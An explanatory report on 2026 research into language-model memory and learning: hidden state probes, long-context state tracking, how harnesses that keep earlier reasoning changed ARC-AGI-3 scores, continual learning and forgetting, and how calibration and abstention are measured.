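Another experiment looked for information that never appears in the text but is easier to test for than a thought. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open-weight model, and about 4,000 invented records of people using a login page. Three failed attempts locked the account, and logging out reset the number of failures to zero. At any moment a session was in one of six states, such as "logged in", "two failures" or "locked". The records listed only the events, so a reader had to work out the state from them.

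The experimenters trained a probe, a simple statistical tool for reading a particular fact from a model's activations. It identified the correct state 88.6% of the time. A similar tool given only the words of the transcript got 76.9%, and always guessing the most common state would have got 20%. When the state depended on the order of events, such as whether someone logged in before or after logging out, the probe got 80.8%, while no method that ignores order could have got more than 60.4%. The activations therefore contained a partly worked-out state that was not written anywhere in the text.

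This doesn't conflict with the number-guessing results. The model can work out the login state from the events each time it reads them, but nothing in the text determines a random number that the model never wrote down.

However, the small model couldn't count failed attempts up to three. In the cases where order mattered, the probe distinguished "two failures" from "locked" only 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. The probe correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time right after the second failed attempt, but only 10% of the time after five to eight irrelevant events, when it usually classified the state as "locked" instead.

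The experimenters then tested whether the model had stored a wrong count or had no clear count. They trained two new probes on different halves of the data and compared them on cases where the original probe had confused these two states. If the model had stored a definite but wrong state, both probes should have found it. They agreed only 34% of the time, so the model probably had not stored one. The experiment did not test whether the model uses the information the probe can read. Larger models may well track the count more accurately.

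### Long sequences in late 2026

By November 2026, leading models could track some kinds of change over very long texts but not others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking tasks by their mathematical structure and tests models on each kind.

Remembering which of several buttons someone pressed last is one of the easier tasks, because a model only needs to find the most recent press. Working out whether a lamp is on after thousands of presses of the same switch is harder, because every press counts and a single mistake reverses the answer. Tracking five objects that keep changing places is harder still, because the order of the moves also matters.

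The leading models did well on the two easier classes of tasks. On the two harder classes, their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Some of these were reasoning models, so writing out steps had not solved the problem at that length. A short computer program can follow such a sequence of changes without error, so a model that is allowed to write and run one doesn't have to track them itself.

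Smaller pre-trained models were also sensitive to the sequence's format, so the researchers tried six formats and reported each model's best result. A user who chose a less suitable format could expect worse results.

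## What changes when a model keeps its earlier reasoning?

Gemini 3 lost its secret word in Hangman because the chat software threw away the reasoning that contained it. Losing earlier reasoning can also spoil a long task. A model may take hundreds of actions in one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and what it works out on the tenth can help on the hundredth only if the harness keeps it. In 2026, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation each ran a model on the same games under two sets of rules about what to keep between moves. Their results amount to a natural experiment on memory within a single task.

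### What each harness keeps

On every move in the foundation's Standard harness, the software sends the model the current board and a record of earlier moves with their accompanying notes. The model reasons privately, then replies with an action and any notes for later moves. The software carries out the action, saves the reply and deletes the private reasoning.

In the version OpenAI examined in July, the software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most about 42 boards. A full game can easily take several times that many actions.

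The Provider Adapter replaces both deletions with features that the model's company designed. It keeps the private reasoning (retained reasoning), and when the conversation gets too long, it summarises the older part instead of deleting it (compaction).

| Material | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the model's replies | Keeps them while they fit | Keeps them, or a summary |
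| Private reasoning | Deletes it after each move | Keeps it, or a summary |
| Oldest messages when space runs out | Deletes them | Replaces them with a summary |

Suppose a model has two theories about why its paint missed the target, and an experiment rules one out. If its notes mention only the action it took, the Standard harness keeps no record of the rejected theory, and the model may waste moves testing it again. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning can see that it has already tested that theory.

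### OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction turned on. On the 25 public games, the model scored 38.3% with these settings in OpenAI's own harness, up from 13.3% with the official harness, and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

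OpenAI first turned on retained reasoning. Sol then reasoned more briefly before each move, because it could build on its earlier analysis of the game, and it followed more coherent strategies. Adding compaction helped Sol preserve what it had learned over longer runs, which raised the score further and saved more tokens. OpenAI gives only the combined figures, so we don't know how much each setting contributed.

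In one game, no leading model on the foundation's leaderboard had got past the first level, but with OpenAI's harness, Sol completed all six. Sol could evidently solve the game, but the official harness had kept it from building on its discoveries.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model could do better than its official score, and its test used the easier public games. The foundation's September tests of GPT-6 Astra are stronger evidence because they used 55 games that the public cannot see.

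### GPT-6 Astra with and without its reasoning

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. The table gives each run's score and its total cost to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
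| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Going from low to maximum effort raised Astra's score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by less than one point in the Provider Adapter. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct its understanding of the game before every move, and it does this better with more effort. A model that keeps its reasoning can do most of that work once and then add to it.

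The adapter also made the runs cheaper at every level. Among the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the foundation found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster. Keeping more information gave the model more to read, but avoiding repeated work saved more than the extra reading added.

Reasoning effort might still affect scores on harder games, since scores close to 100% on these games leave little room for improvement. Even here, the adapter run with no reasoning effort cost about $6,000 more than the run at maximum effort, probably because Astra needed more moves.

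In the bottom row of the table, the adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% with effort set to "none". Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to retain at that setting, so retained reasoning can hardly explain the gain. Compaction is a more likely explanation, because it keeps a summary of early discoveries that the Standard harness would eventually delete, but the foundation did not test the two features separately.

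### The gap in later models

The newest models do better in the Standard harness, but most still gain a lot from the adapter. Faisal gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming the harness. This is almost certainly an adapter score, because the same list uses the other two models' adapter scores.

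| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by about two in the adapter. The three models' scores span 31 points in the Standard harness and less than three in the adapter. Since all three can solve nearly everything when they keep their reasoning, their Standard scores now mainly reflect how well they work without it. That probably depends largely on writing good notes, a useful skill but a much narrower one than solving unfamiliar problems.

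### Harnesses that contain human knowledge

Neither retained reasoning nor compaction gives a model any information about the games. Other harnesses do, which makes their scores harder to interpret. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. One of these harnesses, from Duke University, took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on another game, BP35.

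*ARC-AGI-3* names the three games that the researchers worked from, and neither TR87 nor BP35 is among them. The example therefore shows that a hand-built strategy can transfer to one new game and be useless on another. It does not support The Decoder's description of the result as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one.

Opus 4.6 won TR87 after people supplied a good way of approaching the game. The win showed that the model could read the board and use the controls well enough, so its earlier failure on that game came from lacking a good approach rather than from a problem of perception.

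More human guidance doesn't always help. Tufa Labs, which won the foundation's interim prize, found that its model did worse with hand-crafted tools than when it was left to improvise. According to ARC Prize, the team attributed its gains to better underlying models and to showing the model pictures of the board. Its harness deleted the oldest messages to make room for new ones, so a system can do well without a full history if it has other ways to work.

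### Searching a complete history

In an unfamiliar game, summaries and notes can both leave out something important, because whoever writes them doesn't yet know what will matter later. For example, a colour change that looks decorative on the first level may be needed to solve the fifth.

Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, avoid that decision by keeping everything. After every action, their harness records the action, the model's summary of its plan, the resulting board, and the level and score in a text file. Some of these files grew beyond 320,000 lines, far too long for a context window, so the model searches them with code, for example to find every action that changed the score. In one game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator based on its theory of the rules and replayed its recorded actions through it. Where the simulated boards differed from the real ones, the model corrected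 its theory.

The comparison was a coding agent that had the same tools but no log, though it could write its own notes and save boards to files. On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, adding the log raised GPT-5.5's average score from 24.0% to 41.2%. The average gain across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 was 18 points. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, which according to OpenAI already retains reasoning and uses compaction, so a complete record seems to add something beyond those two features.

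Storing the log was not enough. When GPT-5.5 had the log but could only read files, it scored 23.1%, slightly less than the agent with all the tools but no log. Adding a text-search tool raised the score to 27.2%, and letting the model run Python raised it to 38.3%. Letting it write and edit files as well raised the score to 41.2%.

Fox and colleagues also deleted the model's own files after every call. The score of the agent with the log barely changed, from 41.2% to 40.7%, while the score of the agent without it fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. In another test, they cut the amount of text GPT-5.5 could hold before compaction from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, which lowered the score only when the agent had no log. A model with a searchable record can apparently work with a fairly small context because it can fetch what it needs.

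The log made little difference in games such as cd82, where the current board shows most of what a player needs. But in m0r0, a maze in which the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. Using the log, the model worked out how the blocks moved, wrote those rules as code, and searched for routes of more than 50 actions.

Some rival harnesses contain far more instructions. WorldModeler, for example, has two helper agents and a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the model to build and maintain a simulator. It scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5, four points more than the log-based harness. The log-based harness has a prompt of about 30 lines and used less than a fifth as many tokens, adjusted for price. Scores varied a lot from run to run, and WorldModeler's score comes from a single attempt at each game, so a four-point difference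 is not strong evidence that the longer instructions helped.

With a limit of 2,000 actions, Fable 5 averaged 97.4% over 25 games when Fox and colleagues counted the better of up to two runs on each game. No game can score above 100%, so Fable 5 must have scored at least 35% on every one, including BP35, on which Opus 4.6 had scored zero. Fable 5 is a stronger model, so the log doesn't account for all of the improvement on BP35, but Fable 5 achieved it without a strategy written for that game.

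### Which score measures the model?

OpenAI argues that benchmark results rarely depend on the model alone, but also on the settings, harness and prompt. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that deletes this reasoning therefore tests the models under conditions that users of those products do not encounter.

Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general-purpose settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that companies offer different settings, which makes comparisons less even, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

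There is still a good case for a common interface. If one company's software writes better summaries than another's, that company's model may score higher without being any better at the games. The foundation can also read the notes in the Standard harness, but not the reasoning that the adapter carries forward. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with those notes alone.

A common interface may still favor some models, however. The Decoder describes a disagreement over whether the foundation tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of connection that lacked features already available for Claude. The interface has also changed over time. According to ARC Prize, when the foundation rewrote its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, it did not retest the six models it had already scored because it estimated that doing so would cost $40,000.

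Confusing the two harnesses has already led to misleading comparisons. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did the same, and gives Astra's comparable score as 62.7%. The Decoder's comparison of Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% has a different flaw, because Sol's score is from the public games and Opus 5's is from the harder hidden ones.

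TNW also objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This objection is weaker because, as TNW notes, any developer can use the same features. The adapter score is more informative for someone deciding whether to use Astra. Its test conditions are also closer to those of the human players, who had no scratch pad but could remember their earlier thoughts. The Standard score is more useful for comparing how well models manage with limited notes. A score from a harness with a built-in strategy partly measures the work of the people who devised the strategy.

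The foundation now publishes Standard and adapter scores side by side. In April it predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their products, as happened with chain of thought. Retained reasoning and compaction fit that pattern, so what counts as model and what counts as harness is likely to keep changing.

### How much of the failure was lost memory?

In May, the foundation traced GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.7's scores of below 1% to what The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* calls systematic error patterns. OpenAI's findings suggest that some of those errors may instead come from forgetting. GPT-5.5 went back to guessing Tetris after it had spotted the mirror effect, as one would expect from a player that keeps forgetting its earlier reasoning. Opus 4.7's habit of sticking to a wrong theory is harder to explain this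 way.

A rough way to estimate the role of memory is to ask how much of a model's missing score the better harness recovers:

share recovered = (score with − score without) / (100% − score without)

The better harness closed 25.0 of the 86.7 points between GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games and a perfect score, or about 29% of the gap. For GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the hidden games, it closed 35.9 of 37.3 points, or about 96%. The hidden games are harder, so the difference in games doesn't explain why Astra recovered so much more. If the target is instead OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, the better harness closed about 72% of Sol's gap.

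Lost memory therefore explains a large part of Sol's failure to match ordinary players, but less than a third of its failure to master the games. The models that scored below 1% in March had other problems too. Even with a complete log and the ability to run code, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 scored only 41.2% and 42.4% on the easier public games, although the limit of 500 actions may have lowered their scores somewhat.

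The models also improved. Between July and September, OpenAI's best score in the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, even though that harness still discarded private reasoning. Most of that rise must have come from better reasoning, better notes or both. By the end of the year, lost memory explained nearly all of the leading models' remaining errors on these games in the Standard harness.

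## Can a model go on learning after training?

Continual learning is the ability to gain lasting knowledge or skill from experience after the main training has ended. What a model works out during one of the ARC-AGI-3 games stays in its context and is lost when the session ends, whereas an employee who learns something on Monday normally still knows it on Friday. The Microsoft team that tested GPT-4 in 2023 listed continual learning among the abilities the model lacked.

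Suppose an assistant answers questions about an online shop's sales database. On Monday it reports headphone sales of $4.2 million. The manager replies that the database stores electronics prices in cents, so the true figure is $42,000, and the assistant applies this rule for the rest of the session. On Friday, in a new session, the manager asks about keyboard sales. The model's weights, which normally stay fixed in use, have not changed since Monday, and the new context doesn't include the manager's correction, so the model is likely to make the same mistake.

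### Why training on the correction can do damage

The developer could train the model on Monday's conversation. But a network stores its skills in shared weights, so a change that teaches it one skill can damage another. For example, a network might have just two weights, both equal to 1, and an old task that requires them to add up to 2. A new task requires the first weight to be 3. Training on the new task alone raises the first weight to 3 but leaves the second at 1, because the new task doesn't depend on it. The sum is now 4, so the network fails the old task, even though weights of 3 and −1 would suit both tasks.

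Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces its discovery to experiments in 1989. Language models forget in the same way. *TFGN* (2026) describes a model that answered maths prompts with fragments of JavaScript after training on JavaScript, and answered prose prompts with Chinese characters after training on Chinese.

The usual protection against forgetting is rehearsal, or mixing old examples into the new training. In the two-weight network, this would push the second weight to −1. Rehearsal requires the original training data, however. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) studied forgetting when that data is unavailable. They found that it happens mostly in the numbers a model uses to score possible next tokens, specifically those for tokens that rarely appear in the new text. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed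 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights; the eighth was unstable. Repairing the same numbers after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to work while the model is learning.

### Keeping Monday in the context

The manager could avoid the problem by never ending Monday's session. Leading models accept about a million tokens, so an assistant that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day would have room until Friday evening. But models use their context less well as it fills.

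OpenAI's MRCR test measures recall. Its hardest version hides eight near-identical requests (for a poem about the same animal, for example) in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. GraphWalks tests reasoning over a long text. The prompt lists many links between points, and in the breadth-first version the model must follow them outward from a starting point for a set number of steps. The table gives MRCR results from OpenAI and GraphWalks results that Agentpedia takes from Anthropic's documentation.

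| Test | Model | Shorter context | Longer context |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000 tokens) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000 tokens) | 79.4 (1 million) |

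Recall improved quickly during 2026. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in March Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on MRCR at a million tokens. Six months later Astra scored 96.3%, an error rate of 3.7% compared with 24%. Reasoning over the same amount of text is harder than recall. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 when it only had to name the points that link directly to a given one, but 18 points lower on the breadth-first version of the test.

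Other tests showed the same difference between looking up information and working with it. *LEAPS* (2026) compared 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Models that performed similarly on recall tests differed in how well they tracked changes and learned patterns from the text, and these abilities declined as the input grew. Post-trained models often did worse than the versions they came from, which suggests that training for reasoning can harm other uses of a long context. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models of early 2026 did well on easy tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply on harder tasks of the same length.

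The position of the correction matters too. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, made the least use of evidence near the middle of the context, even in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. A remark about cents with weeks of other work before and after it is in the part of the context where a model is least likely to use it.

### Writing the correction down

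The harness can save a note on Monday, such as "electronics prices are in cents", and put it back into the context on Friday. If there are thousands of notes, it needs a way to choose which ones to include. A common method turns each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new question, and retrieves the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's.

This can go wrong at every stage. The model may write "corrected the headphone figure" and leave out the general rule. A question about keyboards may not retrieve a note about headphones. If the shop converts its prices to dollars on Wednesday, the note becomes false, and an assistant that follows it on Friday will report sales a hundred times too low. As *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out, an agent that relies on such a system sees only what the system wrote and then retrieved, never the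 raw history. Many memory tests ask questions about old conversations. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) instead has the agent change things in a simulated world, and in its hard cases the agent succeeds only if it acts on the latest version of a fact.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests almost exactly the shop's situation. An agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews in which electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. It can run up to 15 queries per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong. The benchmark's five other tasks include forecasting sales, mapping radio channels and playing poker.

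To separate learning from general ability, the team ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The table gives the average gain over the six tasks.

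| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| History with compaction (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes the model rewrites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Facts retrieved by meaning (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
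| A "playbook" updated after each question (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes the model rewrites | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. In this table, the full history did beat the notes and the playbook, but Mem0 matched it on gain. With a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, notes did slightly better than the full history. The tasks also favour the full history because they are only tens of questions long, while an assistant that works for a year will produce far more text than any context window can hold.

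Even the best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. It improved clearly at forecasting sales and mapping radio channels, but hardly at all at poker, adapting to a codebase or drawing conclusions from disease studies. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. The manager's assistant could similarly hold on to a belief that was once right, by continuing to divide by 100 after the database had changed.

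These models date from spring 2026, and companies have since built more memory into their products. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next in Codex, its coding tool, and search the earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. This resembles the searchable log that helped models in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and uses its own notes to improve its work.

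### Putting the correction into the weights

Developers normally teach a model from examples by training it to reproduce an expert's answers. The expert's wording differs from the model's in many ways unrelated to the lesson, and the training changes the weights to match those too. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler method in which the model learns from itself.

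The method uses two copies of the model. The "student" sees only the question, say about keyboard sales, and writes an answer. The "teacher" sees the same question together with an expert's worked answer, which divides the prices by 100. The teacher does not write anything for the student to copy. Instead, at each token of the student's answer, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If x is the question, c the worked answer and y the student's answer, training reduces the average of

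log [ P(y | x) / P(y | x, c) ]

over the answers the student writes. Where the answer has to either divide by 100 or not, the student might give division a probability of 10% and the teacher 95%, so training changes the student a good deal. In the rest of the answer, where the two copies mostly agree, it changes very little. After enough training, the student divides by 100 without seeing the worked answer. In practice, the team got its best results from a variant that weights each possible token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's.

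The method depends on the teacher being good, and Shenfeld and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The model chose the right software tool for 42% of requests on its own, and for 100% when its context included the matching worked answer. That answer contained the solution, so the test shows that the teacher can use an example but doesn't measure how much a student learns from it. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained on the experts' wording did, differing from it by 0.68 rather than 1.26 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

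The team then taught one model three skills in turn: chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With ordinary training, the model got worse at each skill once it began to learn the next. With self-distillation, it learned all three and kept its earlier skills. Forgetting is therefore avoidable, at least when a small model learns three skills. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for a related method. A model trained this way learned a programming task and lost less of its other abilities than it did with the reward-based training used for DeepSeek-R1.

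Self-distillation can also harm a model. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tried it on five small reasoning models, giving the teacher full solutions to maths problems. All five scored lower on competition maths afterwards, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B fell the most, from 37.2% to 30.8%.

The likely reason is that a teacher model that can see the solution has little need to reconsider its steps. Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" or "maybe" before they reconsider a step. The informed teacher gives these words a low probability, so the student learns to write fewer of them. The student then stops checking and backtracking on problems whose solutions it hasn't been shown. Two comparisons support this explanation. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose to 39.2% when a larger teacher trained it without seeing the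 solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher had them. A larger model lost almost no accuracy when the researchers turned off written reasoning during its training.

Kaur and colleagues trained models on a subject the models were already good at, so their results don't rule out teaching a model a new fact this way. The results do show that testing only the new skill could miss the damage. The maths models did as well as before, or better, when they had to keep their answers short, and did worse only when they could reason for longer.

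Most of these experiments used a prepared set of lessons. *CLaaS* (2026) comes closer to learning on the job because it updates a deployed model from feedback on its work. It also rehearses earlier experience to limit forgetting. Another approach, test-time training, adjusts weights or a trainable memory using the input the model is working on.

A company with millions of customers also shouldn't put the rule about cents in weights they all share, because the rule is private to one shop and false for others. The company could give each customer a small set of extra weights, but it would then have to store, test and update all of them.

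### Is this the main obstacle to replacing workers?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued that models do not improve with practice as people do. He had spent over a hundred hours on tools that used models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors also made mistakes at first, but they noticed them and learned what his audience liked, whereas a model began every session at the same level. He compared writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil a written account of what went wrong.

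Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him that the problem is important. The scientists Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik broadly agree too. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* covers their proposal for systems that decide for themselves what to learn.

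Researchers at Anthropic were more optimistic. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the magazine Transformer, reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had seen evidence that continual learning was easier than it looked, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. In a later essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the strongest case against his own view. Many employees need six months to become useful, but if a model could hold those six months in its context, it wouldn't need to change its weights. Patel replies that a context can't keep growing forever, and that people compress their experience rather than keep a full record of it, which helps them generalise. Lessons that stay in one customer's context also can't help anyone else.

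Results from long-running agents partly support the optimists. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks for 12 hours at a time, with files and other outside memory. The version with a million-token context scored 5.8 points higher than the version with 200,000 tokens after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. More context therefore helps even an agent that can take notes, though the gain was modest for five times as much context.

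*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a job. It consists of 120 series of five linked assignments, written by professionals. In one series, an engineer's first assignment is to list the bug fixes that affect a chip, and the later ones reuse the list to test, patch and document the chip. Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code, did best. With one revision allowed after feedback, it passed the first assignment in 86% of the series and all five in 23%.

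Most of this drop comes from the rules rather than from a failure to learn. Missing one requirement out of about 27 fails an assignment, and a failed assignment ends the series. Opus 5 reached the last assignment in 40 series and passed it in 28 of them, or 70%, although the last assignments have the longest lists of requirements. The researchers did not repeat the test with the agent's memory wiped between series, so nobody knows how much its experience helped. The software clearly mattered, since the same six models averaged 28% in one harness and 17% in another.

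Frequent retraining won't help the shop by Friday. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is dated 1 September, and Epoch AI had tested Fable 5.2 by November. New versions can fix weaknesses that many customers share, but they won't learn one shop's rule about cents unless they are trained on the shop's data.

The saxophone comparison is too pessimistic for rules that someone can put into words, since a note is usually enough to convey them. It fits matters of taste better, such as the graphic style that Fable 5.1 failed to pick up from Epoch's examples. Patel expected gradual progress. In December 2025 he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would soon release something they called continual learning, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

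It is less clear that the inability to learn after training is the main obstacle. The projects in the Remote Labor Index are single freelance jobs, which give a worker little time to learn on the job, yet even the best model still failed most of them in mid-2026. Scores had also risen quickly even though models could not learn from one client to the next. Models were failing at much of this work for other reasons, and developers were reducing those failures.

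## Can a model tell what it does not know?

A gap in a model's knowledge does the most harm when nobody notices it. The online shop's assistant could have asked whether electronics prices were in cents. Because it didn't, only someone who knew the business could catch its mistake.

Noticing and admitting a gap involves three abilities:

- carrying an internal signal of uncertainty, so that the model's activations differ when its answer is likely to be wrong
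- stating a confidence that matches how often it is right
- abstaining, which means declining to answer (for instance by replying "I don't know") when the risk of error is too high

Recognizing that it does not know an answer, stating low confidence, and abstaining are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the others. It may carry an internal signal of not knowing that never affects its answers, or state low confidence and answer anyway. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on abstention, leaves open whether abstaining can be a skill that carries over from one subject to another.

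### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 70 right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. Models usually state different levels of confidence for different answers, so researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, measure the gap in each group, and average the gaps:

calibration error = average of |stated confidence − share right|

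If the model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, that group has no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the calibration error over all 200 answers is 10 points.

A model can be well calibrated and still give users no way to tell which answers to trust. For example, a model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has zero calibration error, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Conversely, a model that states 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one is badly overconfident, but anyone who noticed the pattern could identify all its mistakes.

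The usual measure of this ability to rank answers is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that states 50% every time scores 0.25. A model that states 90% every time and gets 70 out of 100 answers right also scores 0.25 (0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9²). If it had stated 70% every time, it would have scored 0.21.

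### Counting errors and abstentions

Stated confidence is useful only if someone acts on it. Often the model itself must decide whether to answer or abstain, and accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well it decides. Here are the results of two imaginary models on the same 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 35 | 5 | 25 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

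Model A scores 10 points higher than the other model on accuracy, but 15 points lower when each error cancels out a right answer. It is the better choice as long as an error does less than 0.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which may be true of suggestions for a quiz night but not of drug doses. Most tests count only right answers, which rewards models for guessing.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test that counts errors and abstentions separately. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each has a short, exact answer that normally only an expert would know. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly right and 28.0 as wrong. Models can't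 use search or other tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Two of the measures are

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Model A's would be 35/40, or 88%, and Model B's would be 10/50, or 20%.

If a model has a chance p of being right, answering changes its expected total by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so answering raises the expected total whenever p is above 50%. A model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would abstain on many questions it should answer to maximise its index.

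Only three of the 36 models in the first round, in November 2025, scored above zero on the index. Jackson and colleagues point out as a weakness that a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The most cautious model tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

### Scores in late 2026

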